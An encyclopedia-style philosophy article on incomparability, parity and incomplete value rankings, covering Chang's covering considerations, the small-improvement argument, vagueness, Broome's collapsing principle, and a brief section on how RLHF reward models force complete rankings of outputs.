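# Incomparability, parity and incomplete value rankings in complex tradeoffs

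## What a complete ranking is and how it can fail

A ranking of options is complete when, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Economists commonly assume that people's rankings are complete, but many philosophers doubt that the ranking of options by how good they are always is. Suppose a hospital cares about both years of life saved and fair access to care, and can pay for one of two new programmes. Programme A scores 8 on years of life saved and 4 on fair access, while Programme B scores 4 on years of life saved and 8 on fair access. If the ranking is complete, then A is better overall, B is better overall, or the two are exactly as good as each other. Philosophers dispute whether it is possible that none of these is true.

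Each programme's scores add up to 12, but the programmes are equally good only if a point of fair access is worth exactly one point of life-years, which someone would have to show. People who weigh the two criteria differently will rank the programmes differently. Health planners face similar choices when they want both to produce as much health as possible and to spread it equally. Herlitz (2025) argues in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* that unless one aim has absolute priority, there will be pairs of outcomes where one contains more health, the other spreads it more equally, and neither is better.

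### Building a ranking from one relation

Logicians usually start from the single relation "at least as good as", for which they write ≽. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard definitions:

- A is *better* than B when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- A and B are *equally good* when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.
- A ranking is *complete* when, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
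- A ranking is *transitive* when A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

The entry is mainly about preferences, meaning what a person or group ranks higher, but the same logic applies to claims about what is in fact better, regardless of anyone's preferences. The definitions leave one case uncovered, in which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Such a pair is a gap in the ranking.

Completeness and transitivity are separate demands. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A has ranked every pair, so her ranking is complete, but it is not transitive because it runs in a circle. The hospital's ranking might instead be transitive but incomplete, because it doesn't rank options A and B against each other.

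Some gaps in a ranking don't matter. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether and how the person could complete them. Sometimes there is exactly one way to do so, because she already had a complete ranking but had not examined her preferences closely enough or lacked some fact. Sometimes there are several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Sometimes she cannot complete the ranking at all, typically because the options differ in ways she cannot weigh against each other; the entry's example is someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Much of the philosophical debate is about which of these descriptions fits the hard cases.

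### Why one number per option leaves no gaps

Giving every option a single real number makes the ranking complete. The proof takes two lines, with u(A) standing for the number that A receives:

1. Let A ≽ B hold exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).
2. Of any two real numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

The ranking is transitive because ≥ is transitive. The proof doesn't depend on what the numbers measure or how carefully they were chosen.

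Herlitz gives an example from health economics using the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which multiplies years of life by a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for the absence of ill-health. Medical technology P extends life by 10 years and improves quality of life by 0.2 for 8 years, which comes to 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 QALYs. Technology Q extends life by 8 years and improves quality by 0.5 for 8 years, which comes to 8 + 4 = 12 QALYs, so Q ranks higher. If the two kinds of benefit are counted separately, P has 10 for added life and 1.6 for added quality, while Q has 8 and 4. Each technology is ahead on one count, and these figures alone don't determine which is better. Herlitz argues that if the two benefits really do leave a gap in the ranking, the QALY totals describe them inaccurately, because the totals impose an order where there is none.

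Some options can still be compared when each has two numbers. A version of Q that added only 7 years of life would be worse than Q, because Q is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Decision theorists say that Q *dominates* the weaker version. Neither hospital programme dominates the other, but one could still be better, since dominance is a safe way to establish that an option is better but may not be the only way.

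### Better in what respect?

One thing can be better than another only in some respect. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incomparability, compares "better" with "greater". A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or in mass, but it can't simply be greater. Even the pairs that are proverbially impossible to compare are easy to compare once someone names the respect. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, and oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy. Chang calls this respect the *covering consideration* (in the 1997 essay, the "covering value"). Every evaluative comparison therefore relates three things: the two options and the consideration that covers both.

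The covering consideration also determines what counts as a reason for a choice. In one of Chang's examples, the judge of a piano competition must choose between Anastice and Beatrice on musical talent. The judge cannot justify giving Anastice the prize on the grounds that she played the judge's favourite Chopin. People sometimes switch considerations to avoid a difficult comparison. Someone who cannot tell whether a Hitchcock thriller or a Bach concert would give more pleasure may choose by novelty instead. On Chang's account, that person now faces a different choice and has not resolved the original one.

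For the hospital, it is trivial that A is better for years of life saved and B for fair access. If the ranking has a gap, it is under a wider consideration that includes both, such as the overall good the programme would do. Philosophers disagree about how specific this consideration must be. Some accept bare "goodness" or "value". Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, replies that values have no ranking in the abstract. An emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day when she could manage 20, and spends some of the difference on fine meals, has not misjudged what each is worth, even though human life surely matters more than a good dinner. Her options are ranked by the more specific value that matters in her situation, a balanced life.

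### Incommensurable, incomparable, on a par

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This description is purely negative, so it leaves open whether any positive relation holds between them.

*Incomparable* is a stronger term. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* defines two options as incomparable, with respect to a covering consideration, if no positive basic value relation holds between them. A relation is positive if it describes how two things compare, as "better than" does, rather than only how they do not compare, as "not better than" does. The basic relations are those that together cover all the ways two things can compare.

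The traditional list of comparative relations is better, worse and equally good. If this list is complete, "incommensurable" and "incomparable" apply to exactly the same pairs. Chang proposes a fourth relation. Two options are *on a par* when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Her standard example is Mozart and Michelangelo with respect to creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different for a precise tie, yet it sounds wrong to say that they can't be compared at all.

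Whether parity exists is open to argument, but Chang uses an example to show that a definition should not rule it out in advance. Someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" is asked which of two identical bowls of ice cream is more delicious. He says that neither is, so they are incomparable. Most people would tell him that he has overlooked equality, and would try to persuade him with reasons. A philosopher who defines incomparability as the failure of "better", "worse" and "equal" may be making the same kind of mistake by overlooking parity.

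Authors use these terms differently. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* did much to start the modern debate, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that lack a common unit of measurement, which is different from being incomparable. Herlitz calls two items incommensurable when nobody can determine that one is better or that they are equal, which includes cases of vagueness and uncertainty that the stricter definition excludes. In machine learning, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert label two options "incomparable" whenever the expert neither prefers one nor finds them equivalent, so the label also covers parity. One version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* says that two careers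 may be "incomparable" in the sense of purpose they bring, while another version of the same sentence says "incommensurable". The neutral sense is useful in practice because people who disagree about why a pair has no better member and no tie can still agree that they are discussing the same pair.

### Cases that resemble a gap

Incomparability is most often confused with the lack of a common unit. The idea of lacking a common unit goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. (Chang points out that this was not a true example, since the real numbers include both lengths.) Moral philosophers adopted the idea, holding that some values, such as justice and mercy, have no shared unit as lengths have the metre. They may well be right, but things can be ranked without a shared unit, because a ranking needs only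 an order. Chang observes that a state policy of proportionate punishment contributes more to political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket, though no unit measures the difference. If two options cannot be ordered, however, they certainly have no common unit of value.

The numbers in the two-line proof above also need not measure amounts. They can just mark order, with 2 for the better option and 1 for the worse, and every pair of options is still ranked. So rejecting the idea that value comes in units is not enough to allow incomplete rankings.

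One value trumps another when any amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. If life-years trumped fair access, programme A would be better than programme B, and fairness would matter only between programmes that saved the same number of life-years. Some writers have called this incommensurability, because no quantity of the lesser good can make up for a loss of the greater, but the ranking is still complete. In a milder version, which James Griffin called discontinuity, one value outranks any amount of the other only beyond some threshold.

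Trumping does show that the link between numbers and complete rankings holds in one direction only. A set of numbers always yields a complete and transitive ranking, but some complete and transitive rankings have no numbers to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* cites the economist Gérard Debreu's proof that no standard utility function, the economist's name for such an assignment of numbers, can represent a ranking that gives one good absolute priority over another. (The result concerns goods that come in continuously varying amounts. For a short list of programmes with whole-number scores, suitable numbers are easy to find.)

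Some pairs cannot be compared because the covering consideration does not apply to them. Whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue has no answer, since neither is the sort of thing that has a taste, and answering "neither" would misdescribe the problem. Philosophers call such pairs *noncomparable*. With incomparable options, the covering consideration applies to both and the comparison still fails. Chang adds that tastiness does cover a lamp, since it is simply false that a lamp is tasty. Noncomparability has little practical importance, because nobody has to choose between four and blue on grounds of flavour. The hospital's criteria clearly apply to both programmes, so any difficulty it has in comparing them is of another kind.

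### Preference learning

Engineers who train an AI system also need a ranking of its possible outputs. It is hard to write a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that an evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two responses is better. *Preference learning* builds on this ability.

If a hospital manager asks a chatbot whether to fund programme A or programme B, the chatbot might draft one reply in favour of each. A human rater reads both and picks one. Raters do this for many requests, and engineers use their choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that takes a request and a reply and returns a single number. They adjust the model until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Dong (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff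 in Reward Learning*, describes the task as turning the varied judgments of many raters into one score for the quality of each response. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well, without a person having to judge each new one. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become the predominant way of fitting large language models to what people want, according to the survey.

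The question that raters answer sets the covering consideration, even if no one chose it carefully. An informal forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies Chang's framework and suggests asking raters which response is better "with respect to benefiting humanity", instead of asking for separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness. This wording makes the respect explicit, but it cannot guarantee that one response is better in that respect. Raters also usually have no way to report that neither is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that data collectors generally make people state a preference and do not accept "incomparable" as an answer. A reward model that gives every output one number produces a complete ranking, so it ranks even the pairs of outputs that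 the raters could not.

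## The small-improvement argument and other arguments for incommensurability

If a hospital finds that neither of two programmes is better overall, the simplest explanation is that they are tied, which would leave no gap in the ranking. Showing that they are incommensurable requires ruling out a tie, usually by improving one programme slightly and comparing them again.

Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, illustrates the small-improvement argument with a choice between working as a banker and working as an artist, where neither job is better. The bank then adds $500 a month to its offer. The banking job is now better than it was, but it may still not be better than the artist's. If the two jobs had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better of the two. So they were not equally good.

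The hospital can test for a tie in the same way. If it declares programmes A and B tied because both score 12 in total, then raising A's score for life-years from 8 to 8.1 must make A better overall. A manager who doubts that such a small change makes A better should also doubt that the programmes were tied.

### The argument in steps

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. With A+ as a slightly better version of A, and with one covering consideration throughout, it runs as follows:

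1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other.
5. Suppose that A and B are equally good. Then, by 2 and 4, A+ is better than B, which contradicts 3.
6. So A and B are not equally good and, given 1, they are incommensurable.

Authors often omit step 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Transitivity implies it. Suppose A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ were also true, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the assumption that A+ is better than A. So A+ is better than B.

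The experimental philosophers Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter claim that the argument does not need transitivity, because logic alone lets us substitute B for A once A = B. Thomas Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, replies that "=" here means "equally good", not "identical". The principle that equally good things can replace each other in every comparison is a substantial claim about value, and it implies step 4. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove that the argument is valid for a given trio of options if and only if the ranking of those three obeys step 4.

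Transitivity also implies that A+ is neither worse than B nor equal to it, since B would otherwise be better than A, contrary to premise 1. So A+ and B are incommensurable too. Unlike a tie, which any slight improvement to either option would break, incommensurability remains until the improvement is large enough.

In Joseph Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B), and neither career seems better. A slightly more successful legal career (A+) is plainly better than A. If A and B were equally good for her, A+ would be better than B, but Raz thinks it is not.

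In Derek Parfit's version, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equal, the judges would have to place the Second Poet above the Novelist, but Parfit holds that they need not. Someone might agree with him because judges can easily see that one poet is slightly better than another, but learn little from this about how either compares with a novelist.

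Van Hees and colleagues show that the argument also works with a slight worsening or a neutral change instead of an improvement. If a less successful legal career is worse than the original one, but the musical career is not better than the less successful legal career, then the original legal career and the musical career were not equal. Their example of a neutral change is a music lover who enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally. She prefers the first to a famous performance of *Tristan und Isolde* but has no preference between the second and the opera. The second concert and the opera cannot be equal for her, because then she would not prefer the first concert to the opera either.

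### From preferences to values

The argument was originally about what people prefer. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, when he considered adding a small bonus to one of two options that a person seems indifferent between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raleigh credits the philosopher Ronald de Sousa with the first real statement of the argument, published in 1974.

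De Sousa imagines trying to buy a woman's virtue. She is apparently indifferent between keeping it and taking $1,000, and she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. The usual axioms imply that she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue exactly as much as she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. But she is as undecided between her virtue and $1,500 as she was at $1,000. De Sousa concludes that she was never indifferent, and that the alternatives are incomparable for her.

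That conclusion is about one person's preferences, and someone could accept it while holding that one of her options is in fact better. Parfit in 1984, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 1985 and Raz in 1986 put forward versions about value, whose premises concern which option is better. The logic is the same, but the evidence has to be different. A person's failure to prefer A+ to B is strong evidence for a premise about her preferences, but much weaker evidence that A+ is not better than B.

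### Is the improved option really no better?

Premise 2 is the easiest to defend if the change is an improvement with respect to the covering consideration. A higher salary makes a career better as a career if everything else stays the same. Greater success may not make it better if it brings burdens that leave the lawyer with a worse life, so the example must specify an improvement without such side effects.

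Proponents usually stipulate Premise 1. Chang asks her readers to fill in the details of the two jobs in whatever way makes neither better. This is a fair way to describe the kind of case she has in mind, but it cannot establish that any real pair of jobs fits the description.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Someone asked whether the extra $500 makes banking better than art may well decline to say yes. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, distinguishes three possibilities in hard cases like this. It might be false that one option is better and false that they are equal, these claims might be neither true nor false, or one of them might be true although nobody can tell which. The small-improvement argument requires it to be false that A+ is better than B, and a person's inability to see that A+ is better does not show that it is false.

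Two heaps of sand can look so similar in size that nobody can tell by eye which is heavier. Adding a pinch of sand to one makes it heavier than it was, but still nobody can tell whether it is heavier than the other. Anyone who treated these judgments as facts about weight would conclude that the heaps are neither equal nor unequal in weight, which is absurd. The legal scholar Donald Regan thinks the careers are like the heaps. As Raleigh reports his view, a fully rational person would never be justified in asserting premises 1 to 3 together, and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

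Defenders can reply that the two cases feel different. We expect a pair of scales to settle which heap is heavier, and we would be foolish to insist that neither is. A person choosing between careers may know the salaries, the hours and her own talents, and still judge that the raise does not make banking better. It isn't obvious what other fact she would need. This gives premise 3 some support, but she could be wrong that nothing relevant is missing. "Better" could also be vague and have no definite application here. Chang agrees with her critic Justin Klocksiem that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness and that she needs a separate argument to rule it out.

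### Do the premises support each other?

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza object to the small-improvement argument in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument* (2010). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they allow that there might be reasons to believe each premise, but hold that these reasons conflict and so don't support believing all the premises together.

Someone can have reason to believe each of two claims without having reason to believe both together. A detective may have some evidence that the butler acted alone and some evidence that the cook acted alone, but no evidence that both did. A similar conflict could arise in the small-improvement argument if the reason for accepting premise 1 is that the two careers seem evenly balanced. A small addition to one side tips an even balance, so the same observation would count against premise 3. A defender then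 needs a reason for premise 1 that does not suggest a balance, such as the judgment that the careers are good in such different ways that neither outdoes the other.

Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the premises removes the conflict. If he is right, the objection applies only to a particular formulation of the argument. It still matters for anyone who uses the argument on a real case, because many people would naturally explain their verdict that neither option is better by saying "they seem about equal".

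### Giving up transitivity instead

A different response accepts premises 1 to 3 and rejects step 4. Raleigh points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. If the ranking is complete, A and B are equally good, since neither is better. But A+ is better than A and not better than B. So something can be better than one of two equals without being better than the other, and transitivity fails. The three premises, completeness and step 4 cannot all be true, and the example does not show which to reject.

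Raleigh objects that philosophers have presented the small-improvement argument as a simple refutation of completeness, although it presupposes that transitivity is more secure than completeness. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a person with circular preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up where she started. Some philosophers answer that a person who foresees where the trades lead can refuse them. Raleigh adds that money-pump arguments for transitivity themselves assume completeness, so they can't help decide which of the two to keep.

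Giving up transitivity is less damaging here than in the stamp collector's case. Her preferences ran in a circle, so she had no stamp that she liked at least as much as every other. The complete ranking of the careers contains no such circle, because A+ is better than A and B ties with both. A serious drawback remains, because B must be exactly as good as both A and A+, although A+ is better than A. Nothing like this is possible for lengths or weights. Larry Temkin has offered a theory that would allow such a ranking, on which an option has no fixed amount of value and its merits depend on what it is being compared with.

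Van Hees and colleagues also consider a requirement weaker than transitivity, taken from the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Under this requirement, if a chain of "at least as good as" steps leads from one option to another, the second is not better than the first. Suppose again that A and B are equally good. If B were at least as good as A+, a chain would run from A to B to A+, which would violate the requirement because A+ is better than A. So B is not at least as good as A+. If A+ were at least as good as B, it would then be better than B, contrary to premise 3. So there is a gap between A+ and B. If A and B are not equally good, the gap is between A and B. The ranking therefore has a gap in either case. Anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 and insists on a complete ranking has to allow such a chain to lead from one option to a better one.

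Raleigh is weakly inclined to think transitivity more central to rational choice than completeness. The case for putting transitivity first seems somewhat stronger for rankings of value, because it is hard to say what "exactly as good" means if equals cannot replace one another in comparisons. But the example of the two careers does not supply this reason, so anyone making the argument has to add it.

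### Pluralism about value

Older defences of incommensurability started from the nature of values. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are many fundamental values and that they conflict. Chang notes that Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that cannot all be fully realised together. For example, justice may require punishing a criminal when mercy would mean forgiving them, and learning that one's spouse has been unfaithful increases knowledge but reduces happiness. Berlin concluded that a political ideology built around a single value is bound to sacrifice others.

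It doesn't follow that the options are ever incommensurable. It may be impossible to realise two values together even though it is clear which matters more in the case at hand. Pluralism proper is the further claim that the values do not reduce to one "supervalue", as beauty would reduce to pleasure if a painting's beauty were just the pleasure it gave. Pluralism doesn't imply incommensurability either, since options that serve irreducibly different values can still be ranked, as in the example of the merciful traffic warden.

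Incommensurability does not require many values. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest rest on separate basic principles, and two such principles are enough for a conflict that neither can settle. Even one value might be enough. The sharp pleasure of hearing good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach differ in quality as well as amount, and perhaps neither is greater.

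Pluralism could explain why premise 3 is true, but it does not show that the premise is true. If a legal career and a musical career are good in different ways, it makes sense that a little more money would improve one without affecting most of the differences between them.

### Friendship, money and pointless comparisons

Some philosophers argue that certain goods could not exist unless they were incommensurable with others. Raz imagines people being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to compare companionship with money has a symbolic meaning, and only people who refuse are capable of companionship in the full sense. He denies that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, everyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting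 against reason, but Raz thinks they have simply chosen a different kind of life.

Chang raises two difficulties. First, incommensurability now seems to depend on which social conventions a person has joined, such as marriage. Second, as she develops in her encyclopedia entry, the relation between friendship and money looks asymmetric, while incomparability is symmetric (if A is incomparable with B, then B is incomparable with A). A person who would not sell a friendship would gladly give up money to gain one, if that were possible. This suggests that the person ranks friendship above money, at least up to some threshold. Chang calls such cases "emphatic comparability".

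If Chang is right, the small-improvement argument cannot help Raz. Adding $500 to the offer would not make it better than the marriage, but premise 1 would be false because the marriage was already better. Raz also cannot simply infer that friendship and money are incommensurable from the fact that good friends must believe they are. That requirement would explain why friends have the belief, but it would be evidence that the belief is true only if the convention somehow makes it true, which is the part of Raz's view that Chang doubts.

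Elizabeth Anderson gives a more practical argument. She holds that something is good, roughly, if it is rational to value it, and that a comparison that would serve no purpose has no truth value. She argues that comparing might be pointless for several reasons. Ranking every work of art by its intrinsic merit would be foolish and boring. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim rather than rank the options. And if someone could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, in ordinary moral thinking they would consider what they owe to their mother and their friend, rather than which is worth more overall.

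Chang replies that people sometimes do need the comparisons that Anderson calls pointless. A museum that can afford to restore only one of two paintings has a reason to ask which is better. Whims govern only a small range of choices. In the case of the mother and the friend, Chang thinks Anderson wrongly assumes that comparable goods must have some value in common. These replies leave Anderson with the cases in which nobody ever has a reason to compare, where a gap would matter least. Anderson's conclusion also falls short of incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that on her view it is neither true nor false that one of the goods is better, whereas incommensurability requires it to be false.

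### Moral dilemmas

In a moral dilemma, whatever a person does, she fails to do something she ought to do. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. She has the same obligation to save each child, and the two outcomes may be equally bad. Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical. They show that a choice between equally bad options can be as terrible a dilemma as a choice between incommensurable ones.

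Dilemmas in which different values favour different options are better candidates. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to decide during the Second World War whether to leave for England and join the Free French or stay at home with his mother, who needed him. Both considerations are clearly important, and no rule seems to fix how much of one is worth how much of the other.

The pupil would have had something to regret whichever he chose. James Griffin argues that this shows only *irreplaceability*, not that neither option was better. Irreplaceability means that what a person gains by choosing one option does not replace what she loses by giving up the other. For example, someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one scoop of vanilla loses nothing. If the alternative is one scoop of chocolate, she misses something that vanilla can't supply, even if she clearly prefers the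 vanilla. Regret is therefore compatible with having chosen the better option, and it may even be rational.

A small improvement provides a more telling test in the case of Sartre's pupil. Suppose he had learned of a slightly safer route to England. If his options had been tied, that news should have settled the choice in favour of going. If it seems clear that he would still have had no more reason to go than to stay, that is evidence that the options were incommensurable, though premise 3 is as uncertain here as in the case of the two careers.

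## Vagueness, ignorance and the case that everything is comparable

If Sartre's pupil could not say that a slightly safer route made going to England better than staying at home, it doesn't follow that the claim was false. Some philosophers think such claims are neither true nor false, because "better" is vague. Others think they are true or false but that we can't always know which. Still others argue that the meaning of comparative words guarantees a complete ranking.

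### Borderline cases of "better"

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and some fall in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that counting the hairs of the men in between would not settle whether they are bald, because the uncertainty comes from the word "bald" and not from any missing fact about their hair.

"Better" could have borderline cases for a similar reason. Suppose the hospital multiplies each programme's score for fair access by a weight w and adds its score for life-years. Programme A gets 8 + 4w and programme B gets 4 + 8w. A is better if w is below 1, B is better if w is above 1, and they tie if w is 1. Suppose also that the meaning of "better overall" limits w to between 0.8 and 1.25, but no further. On one standard treatment of vagueness, a claim is true if it holds at every weight in that range,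 false if it fails at every one, and otherwise neither true nor false. "A is better", "B is better" and "they are equally good" are then all neither true nor false, but it is still true that one of the three holds, because at each weight one of them does.

There is some reason to think the meaning of such words does leave several weights open. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) liken combining an adjective's dimensions to combining voters' preferences. Using results from voting theory, they argue that there are often several admissible ways to combine the dimensions, which makes the comparisons vague.

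If "better" is vague, the small-improvement argument doesn't show that A and B are incommensurable. Raising A's life-years score to 8.1 gives A+, which beats B if w is below 1.025. So it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B, and the manager is right not to say that it is. She is also right not to say that A is better than B or that B is better than A. She can conclude that it isn't true that A and B are equally good, since it would then be true that A+ is better than B. But she can't conclude that it is false that they are equally good, and incommensurability requires this to be false, along with the claims that A is better and that B is better.

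Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects on these grounds that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vagueness. Wasserman, Klocksiem and Gustafsson have made similar objections. The hospital example also shows why the premises might seem convincing even if they can't all be true. If w is 1, then A+ is better than B and premise 3 is false. If w has any other value, either A or B is better and premise 1 is false. But neither premise is false for every value of w, so someone who considers them one at a time has no clear reason to reject either.

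*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) summarises Chang's argument that hard cases don't behave like borderline cases. We are as willing to call a borderline man bald as to call him not bald, and we can settle the matter by arbitrary decision. In a hard case, Chang thinks, we are inclined to say that neither option is better, but not similarly inclined to say that one is. She thinks an arbitrary decision would leave a real question unanswered, and that people who disagree about the answer disagree substantively.

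Dorr and colleagues reply with a chain of careers that alternates between two professions and gradually improves, in which each career is hard to compare with the next. Someone who says of each neighbouring pair that neither is better will probably also deny that the second career is good and the first is not. But if no step leads from a career that isn't good to one that is, the last career can be good only if the first one is, which is absurd if the chain is long enough. The puzzle has the typical form of a puzzle about vagueness, yet whether a career is good seems as substantive a question as which career is better. If that is right, Chang's tests don't separate hard cases from vague ones, though this doesn't establish that the hard cases are vague.

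### Broome's argument from the collapsing principle

In 1997, the philosopher John Broome made the stronger claim that vagueness and incommensurability cannot both occur in the same series of comparisons. He argued that since vagueness plainly exists, we should give up incommensurability.

Broome compares a series of ever better options with a fixed standard. In his example, which Piggins and Salles (2007) describe, the standard is Stonehenge and the options are churches, from an unimpressive chapel to something as magnificent as St Peter's. The first churches are less impressive than Stonehenge and the last are more impressive, but those in the middle are hard to compare with it.

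The argument relies on what Broome calls the *collapsing principle*. For any x and y, if it is false that y is more impressive than x, and not false that x is more impressive than y, then it is true that x is more impressive than y. Broome intends the principle to apply to every comparative, including "better". It has some appeal, because x seems to have an advantage if the claim in its favour is still open and the claim in favour of y is not. The argument then runs as follows:

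1. Suppose that some churches in the middle are incommensurable with Stonehenge. Then it is false that they are more impressive than Stonehenge, and false that Stonehenge is more impressive than they are.
2. All the later churches are more impressive than those in the middle, so it is also false that Stonehenge is more impressive than any later church.
3. Suppose that "more impressive" is vague, so that there is a later church, C, for which it is neither true nor false that C is more impressive than Stonehenge.
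4. By step 2, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than C. By step 3, it is not false that C is more impressive than Stonehenge. The collapsing principle then makes it true that C is more impressive than Stonehenge.
5. This contradicts step 3, so there is no such church.

The same reasoning excludes borderline churches at the other end of the middle stretch. If any churches were incommensurable with Stonehenge, their range would therefore have sharp boundaries. One church would be incommensurable with Stonehenge, and the next, though only slightly different, would definitely be more impressive. Broome finds it more plausible that the whole middle stretch is vague. The collapsing principle would not apply there, because it is not false that the church is more impressive and not false that Stonehenge is.

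### Counterexamples and repairs

The argument depends on the collapsing principle, which Erik Carlson called dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) and criticized again in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013).

Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome that rankings are complete, have their own counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so by the principle the statue is heavier. Likewise, the statue is not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not determinately false that they are heavier than the statue, so by the principle they are heavier. The statue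 would then have to contain some of the crown but not all of it, which is clearly wrong.

In *Borderline cases and the collapsing principle*, Elson (2014) argues that the principle produces a contradiction from any borderline case, and that if there are no borderline cases it has nothing to apply to. For example, suppose Harry is borderline bald, and has a right to $100 if he is bald and to nothing otherwise. Ann has a right to nothing and Bob has a right to $100. It is false that Ann has a right to more than Harry, and not false that Harry has a right to more than Ann. The principle then implies that Harry does have a right to more than Ann, so he is bald. By the same reasoning, Bob has a right to more than Harry, so Harry is not bald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a 2018 paper by Gustafsson as a source of counterexamples.

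"Heavier" and "more money" are precise in these examples. The vagueness comes from elsewhere, such as what counts as part of the statue. A defender could try to restrict the principle to vagueness in the comparative word itself. Henrik Andersson discusses two strategies for answering Carlson in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle*, and in 2018 he and Anders Herlitz proposed a revised version of the principle that they consider more plausible. Dorr and colleagues regard all principles of this kind as highly controversial and less plausible than the completeness they would help prove.

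Even a restricted version of the collapsing principle may fail to persuade someone who believes in incommensurability. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to a formal model that already allows for incommensurability. In the model, which options are better depends on which preferences are fitting. Suppose one option is better than another only if we are rationally required to prefer it, and that it can be vague what we are required to prefer. It might be clear that we are forbidden to prefer Stonehenge to a certain church, but unclear whether we are required to prefer the church. The collapsing principle implies that this is impossible, but the case seems coherent. The argument therefore gives anyone who doesn't already accept the principle little reason to reject incommensurability.

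### Is vagueness the simpler explanation?

The view that hard cases are vague does not depend on Broome's argument. Almost everyone accepts that words such as "better" have borderline cases. If these borderline cases also explain why people can't rank two careers, we don't need to posit a further phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument from parsimony to Elson and Andersson.

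Parsimony counts only if vagueness explains the evidence equally well. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of hard cases without the collapsing principle. The hospital example supports him on the main feature, since A and A+ can both be hard to compare with B even though A+ is clearly better than A. Broome adds to his own case in a later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*. He observes that neither of two colours may seem redder, yet they may not seem equally red either. He gives two arguments that such cases are generally vague, which he admits are inconclusive, and a further argument based on the practical role of "better".

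This explanation is a problem for anyone who thinks that hard cases show something important about values. If the hospital programmes are a borderline case, they are hard to rank because "better overall" is too vague, and the hospital could remove the difficulty by giving the phrase a more precise meaning. Derek Parfit rejects this explanation for his own examples because he thinks the imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts and used no vague concepts.

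### Ignorance

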